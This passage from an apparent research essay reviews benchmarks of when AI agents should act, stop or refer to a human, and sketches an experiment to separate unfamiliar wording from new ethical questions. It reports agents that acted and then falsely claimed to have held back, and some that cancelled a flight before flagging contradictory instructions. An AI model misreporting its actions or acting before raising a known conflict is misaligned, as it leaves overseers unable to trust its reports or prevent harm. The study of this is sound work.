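Of the 17 models tested by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. The average was 45.7%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. If the two skills were unrelated, a model with those rates would pass about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual average. This suggests that being better at the tasks doesn't make an agent better at recognizing when to stop.

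The models' pass rate was lowest on pairs with conflicting evidence, at 28%, and highest on pairs with missing tools, at 67%. Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

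In a care home, that last failure would defeat the purpose of referral, because a manager who learns of the imitation after the mother has heard it can no longer prevent it. Liu and colleagues found that agents acted and then claimed to have held back in 2.6% of the tasks where they should have stopped. Anyone who relied on the agent's own account would miss these cases.

The benchmark's eight categories are missing parameters, ambiguous actions, conflicting constraints, high stakes, insufficient tools, tool failure, conflicting evidence and emerging risk. No category is defined by a conflict of values, although individual tasks in the high stakes and emerging risk categories could contain one. Those two categories make up about a quarter of the pairs.

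Just telling agents that they may quit seems worth doing. In a 2025 experiment, such a prompt raised average safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03 on a similar scale. These averages don't show whether the agents quit because of risk, missing facts or an unsettled question of value.

### Varying the two kinds of novelty separately

None of these experiments varies the novelty of the input and the novelty of the ethical question independently. Shaw and colleagues come closest to varying the input alone, by changing the text around a fixed moral question. They measured the models' judgements but didn't compute a novelty score or let the models refer a case to a human.

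A full test needs at least four groups of requests. These invented figures show how often a trigger refers each group.

| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled question | 5% | 60% (like case A) |
| New question | 8% (like case B) | 65% (like case C) |

Unfamiliar wording raises the referral rate by 55 or 57 percentage points, and a new question raises it by 3 or 5. A test that compared only the 5% group with the 65% group would make this trigger look like a good detector of ethical novelty. The tests of T3 on abusive posts could similarly overstate how well it detects harm, because the harmful texts also differ from the safe ones in source and style.

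The experiment could use pairs like those in AgentAbstain. A researcher could give an assistant the daughter's message twice, once with a rule about imitating the dead in its instructions and once without. A score computed on the message alone would be the same both times. A model that compares the message with its instructions could follow the rule when there is one and refer the request to a human when there isn't. Adding an unrelated rule of the same length to the second version would check that the model isn't just responding to longer instructions.

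The experiment would also need familiar dilemmas like case D, because several models escalated nearly all of the Moral Machine dilemmas.

As in the CoinRun experiments, the helper never has to work out the right answer. In HiL-Bench, a language model plays the human and gives a stored answer. *Act or Escalate?* counts the recorded human choice as correct.
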